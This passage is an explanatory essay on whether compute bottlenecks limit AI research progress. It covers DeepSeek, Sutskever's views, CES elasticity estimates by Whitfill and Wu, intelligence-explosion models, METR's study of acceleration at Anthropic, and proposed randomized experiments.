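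DeepSeek's research used a lot of compute despite the restrictions. Barnett's catalogue includes five innovations that DeepSeek developed or validated itself. The smallest took about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and the largest $1.7 \times 10^{23}$. Together they took about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than a million times AlexNet's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion of its weights on each of 14.8 trillion word pieces, so its final training run took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The published experiments behind the five methods used about a sixth as much compute as that run.

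DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can produce important methods with much less compute than its richest competitors, but it is weak evidence about research with little compute in absolute terms. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale, and he expects export controls to slow the discovery of such methods, contrary to Barnett's conclusion. Barnett's own trend gives Josephson some support, because chips that are sufficient for today's experiments will become less adequate each year if the typical experiment keeps growing 2.5-fold.

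### Does research need the largest computers?

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that research needs some compute but not necessarily "the absolutely largest amount". He said compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. In his view, compute is now so plentiful that ideas have become scarcer, partly because the success of scaling led every company to do the same thing.

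Sutskever's examples are AlexNet, which used two graphics processors, and the Transformer, whose experiments used no more than 64 by his account and eight by Barnett's. Neither invention needed the largest machines of its day, but these counts don't show how much faster each processor had become. Sutskever also accepts that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its competitors use the same methods.

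Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only because researchers validated it "at higher and higher levels of compute", and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, could tell which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without as much compute as the largest laboratories have.

Sutskever answered that the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. His company had raised $3 billion, and its larger competitors spend much of their money serving customers and developing products. He also argued that a company with a different approach does not need the maximum scale to prove that the approach works. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at a third of its peak speed, $5 billion buys about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or 75 million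 times the compute used in the Transformer's published experiments. Sutskever responded that OpenAI divides this compute among many projects.

He has a stake in the argument, since his company depends on being able to compete with less money. His examples support the claim that a small group can invent an important method. They do not address Patel's question about how to choose among 50 candidates, because AlexNet and the Transformer are already known to have succeeded.

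## Can more research effort make up for missing computing power?

More research effort can probably make up for some missing computing power, but nobody has measured how much. Patel's question about how to choose among 50 candidate ideas is an example. Careful thought might rule out 40 of them, or researchers might have to test all 50 in large experiments. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. The first attempt to estimate it for AI research gave two opposite answers.

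### Ten times the researchers on the same computers

Let $K$ be the compute available for experiments and $L$ the amount of research labour. A production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combines them into a single quantity of research effort:

$$F(K, L) = \left( \gamma K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1 - \gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}.$$

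Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, $F$ becomes $K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, $F$ becomes the smaller of $K$ and $L$.

Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input. It then hires ten times as many researchers but buys no computers. With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1, and research effort rises to

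$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{10}} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8.$$

The table gives the result for other elasticities and other amounts of labour.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0, the extra researchers sit idle because every idea needs its own share of machine time. At higher elasticities they make better use of the machines, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning the same thing from smaller ones. Economists call labour and compute complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements and compute is fixed, adding labour can increase research effort only up to a limit.

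Compute could be a true bottleneck, though, and still leave room for a great deal of progress before it mattered. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, finds that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. With equal weights, the formula gives $2^5 = 32$.

### Two answers from four companies

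Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute that gets its research done. If $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies

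$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}.$$

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line. When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 1 buys ten times as much compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean buying about 380 times as much. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

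Their alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. A laboratory with ten times more compute can run no more of these experiments if its models are also ten times larger. The new equation adds training compute as a variable, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

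The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. In the baseline version, the company has bought far more of the input that got cheaper, so it seems to substitute easily between compute and labor. But suppose its largest models have also grown 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs just as many per employee, so it seems unable to replace these experiments with more labor.

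The choice between the two therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. The history of Muon supports both sides. Its main idea came from a speed contest with small models, but larger runs showed that Muon needed weight decay.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and prices.

| Data | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
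| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, but the estimate of 0.89 (standard error about 0.1) is below 1, while the others in its column are above 1. The case that research effort can easily replace computing power is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

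The data on research compute are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. They had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the result if it were off by the same factor for every company and year, but nobody knows whether it was.

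Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The baseline has better data, but if its equation were right, adding model size should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the answer completely.

### What a low elasticity would rule out

Whitfill and Wu wanted the elasticity in order to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating without any more compute. Let $A$ be the efficiency of algorithms. They assume that it improves at the rate

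$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda},$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ measures how past discoveries affect the next one, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ grows with $A$.

If the elasticity is above 1, the explosion requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, $F$ reaches its ceiling and the explosion requires $\phi > 1$. With $\phi > 1$, discoveries would make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

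One objection to the second condition is that a more efficient algorithm also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. When Bengio and Senécal made their language model 100 times faster to train, they could have tried up to 100 variants in the time that one had taken. If algorithms multiply both inputs in this way, the ceiling rises as they improve, and an explosion no longer needs $\phi > 1$. But the objection fails if researchers have to test ideas on models that use nearly all the compute available for training, because efficiency then makes those models better without reducing the compute they use.

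*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several inputs that could hold back AI research: human judgement, data, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. A bottleneck in any of them would weaken the feedback from better AI to better algorithms. Progress could also come in spurts. For example, if two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that part would save almost nothing.

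The paper roughly calculates how strong the feedback must be to keep progress from slowing. It measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for that effort to double too. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is only about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the gain per point seems to be rising, so this average may understate its current value.

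*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on how far AI can replace human researchers. It models research as a set of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks AI cannot do limit overall progress. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations with fixed compute and a fixed number of humans. The model does not account for the compute that experiments need, and including that limit would lower the figure.

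### If compute grows more slowly

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues takes the pessimistic assumption about substitution as its starting point. Research labour does not appear in the main model at all. Algorithms improve according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is experimental compute and $\beta > 0$ makes ideas harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

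Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. They base compute on OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. With that forecast, agents that succeed half the time on month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

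An appendix adds human labour to the calculation with an elasticity of 1. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Even this small difference seems overstated. The calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but its source for that number, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), gives 0.67 as the weight of compute. With the weights swapped, the slowdown is about 48%.

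Ho and Whitfill base compute's weight on its share of research spending, which they guess is between 59% and 75%. The weight and the share should match if a company spends its research money sensibly. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of two-thirds, ten times more compute gives $10^{2/3} \approx 4.6$ times the research effort, while ten times more labour gives only 2.2 times.

One team of AI forecasters, relying on interviews and surveys, estimates a lower return to compute. By its estimate, ten times more experimental compute would give about 2.5 times more research effort, and a sudden cut to a tenth of today's compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5. But the team also estimates that 100 times more coding labour would only about double research effort, so a low return to compute does not imply that labour can easily replace it.

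In the same team's model, the timing of a halt matters a lot. With one member's settings, AI that can automate coding arrives in 2030. If all growth in experimental and training compute stopped at the start of 2027, this AI would arrive in 2039. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it would arrive in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. Existing computers keep running after growth halts, so the effect is small at first and builds up over the following years. The model is built on an assumption about how labour and compute combine, so these results illustrate the 2.5-fold estimate but don't test it.

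### Faster research at Anthropic

Since 2025, AI systems have supplied a large amount of new research labour, which might look like the experiment economists need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this labour's effects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

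METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

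At first sight this is good evidence that labour can replace compute. But training compute is different from experimental compute, and ruling out the one does not rule out the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

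$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If compute stayed fixed, research labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic increased both together, doubling each would be enough. METR's result is consistent with both cases. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, or 44% of the total acceleration.

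Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of its purchases. A company may not be able to expand experiments as fast as it would like. If additional chips were scarce or much more expensive, Anthropic would have added fewer of them, and labour would have contributed a larger share. Published evidence cannot settle the point, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

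Treating AI as labour is also difficult because AI researchers run on chips, so a company that adds them also uses more compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to take that compute from experiments or other uses. The growth of AI labour at companies that buy more chips every year is therefore weak evidence of what they could do if the supply of chips stopped growing.

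### What the winter can say about the elasticity

During the neural-network winter, compute per training run doubled about every 21 months, while few people worked on neural networks. Because compute and labour moved in different directions, this period should be more informative than recent years, in which companies have expanded both together.

It is hard to say how few people worked on neural networks during the winter. The four main groups and the 28 participants in the first CIFAR summer school give only a rough idea. Conference attendance does not help much, because the figures for AI conferences cover all of AI, and many of the people at NIPS had moved to support vector machines and Bayesian methods. The number of researchers also does not measure their ability, and those who stayed with an unpopular subject for 15 years were not a random sample.

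Suppose, purely for illustration, that the number of neural-network researchers halved while their compute grew 400-fold, and that the weights were equal. The CES formula then gives very different results for research effort by the end of the winter:

| Elasticity | Research effort compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 14 times |
| 2 | 107 times |

Differences this large would be easy to see if there were an agreed measure of how fast neural-network methods improved in those years, but none exists. The weights and the general productivity of researchers are also unknown, so almost any rate of progress would be consistent with almost any elasticity.

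Whitfill and Wu got two answers because compute can be counted in two ways, and the same ambiguity applies to the winter. The compute used in the AT&T group's training runs grew about fortyfold between 1989 and 1998, but each run still took about three days. The researchers therefore had far more raw compute in 1998, but in a given time they could run no more experiments at the size of their current best network than they could in 1989.

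Contributions from outside the field also make research effort harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill point out that estimates of research input tend to omit such spillovers, as when language models adopted an idea from computer vision. During the winter, engineers who designed graphics processors for games did more for neural networks than many people who worked on them directly, but a count of neural-network researchers would not include those engineers.

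The longer history is evidence against an elasticity far below 1 for raw compute. The typical recent innovation in Barnett's catalogue took about a billion times as much compute as one LeNet-5 run, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If the elasticity were that low, labour would have become the only limit long ago and extra compute would now be almost worthless, but laboratories still pay enormous sums for it. This argument is much weaker for near-frontier experiments, because the size of each experiment grew along with the supply of compute.

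### Experiments that could measure it

The direct way to measure the elasticity is to vary one input while holding the other fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment matters because companies usually give the most compute to the teams and ideas they already consider best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories randomize labour as well as compute. Using AI agents instead of human researchers would make such a trial cheaper. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials.

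The cheapest proposal in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. But doubling labour is too small a change to reveal much. In the equal-weights example above, it raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could estimate their progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. A tenfold increase in labour makes the difference much clearer, multiplying research effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

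A randomized trial should therefore use large differences in budget. Some teams should also be able to test their results on bigger models, because a team with little compute may find improvements that work only at small scale. Counting those as full successes would make labour look like a better substitute for compute than it is.

Ho and Whitfill separately propose scaling experiments to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates assume different answers to this question. If small results usually carry over, laboratories don't need experiments near the size of their largest models, and raw compute is the better measure. But testing this at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.
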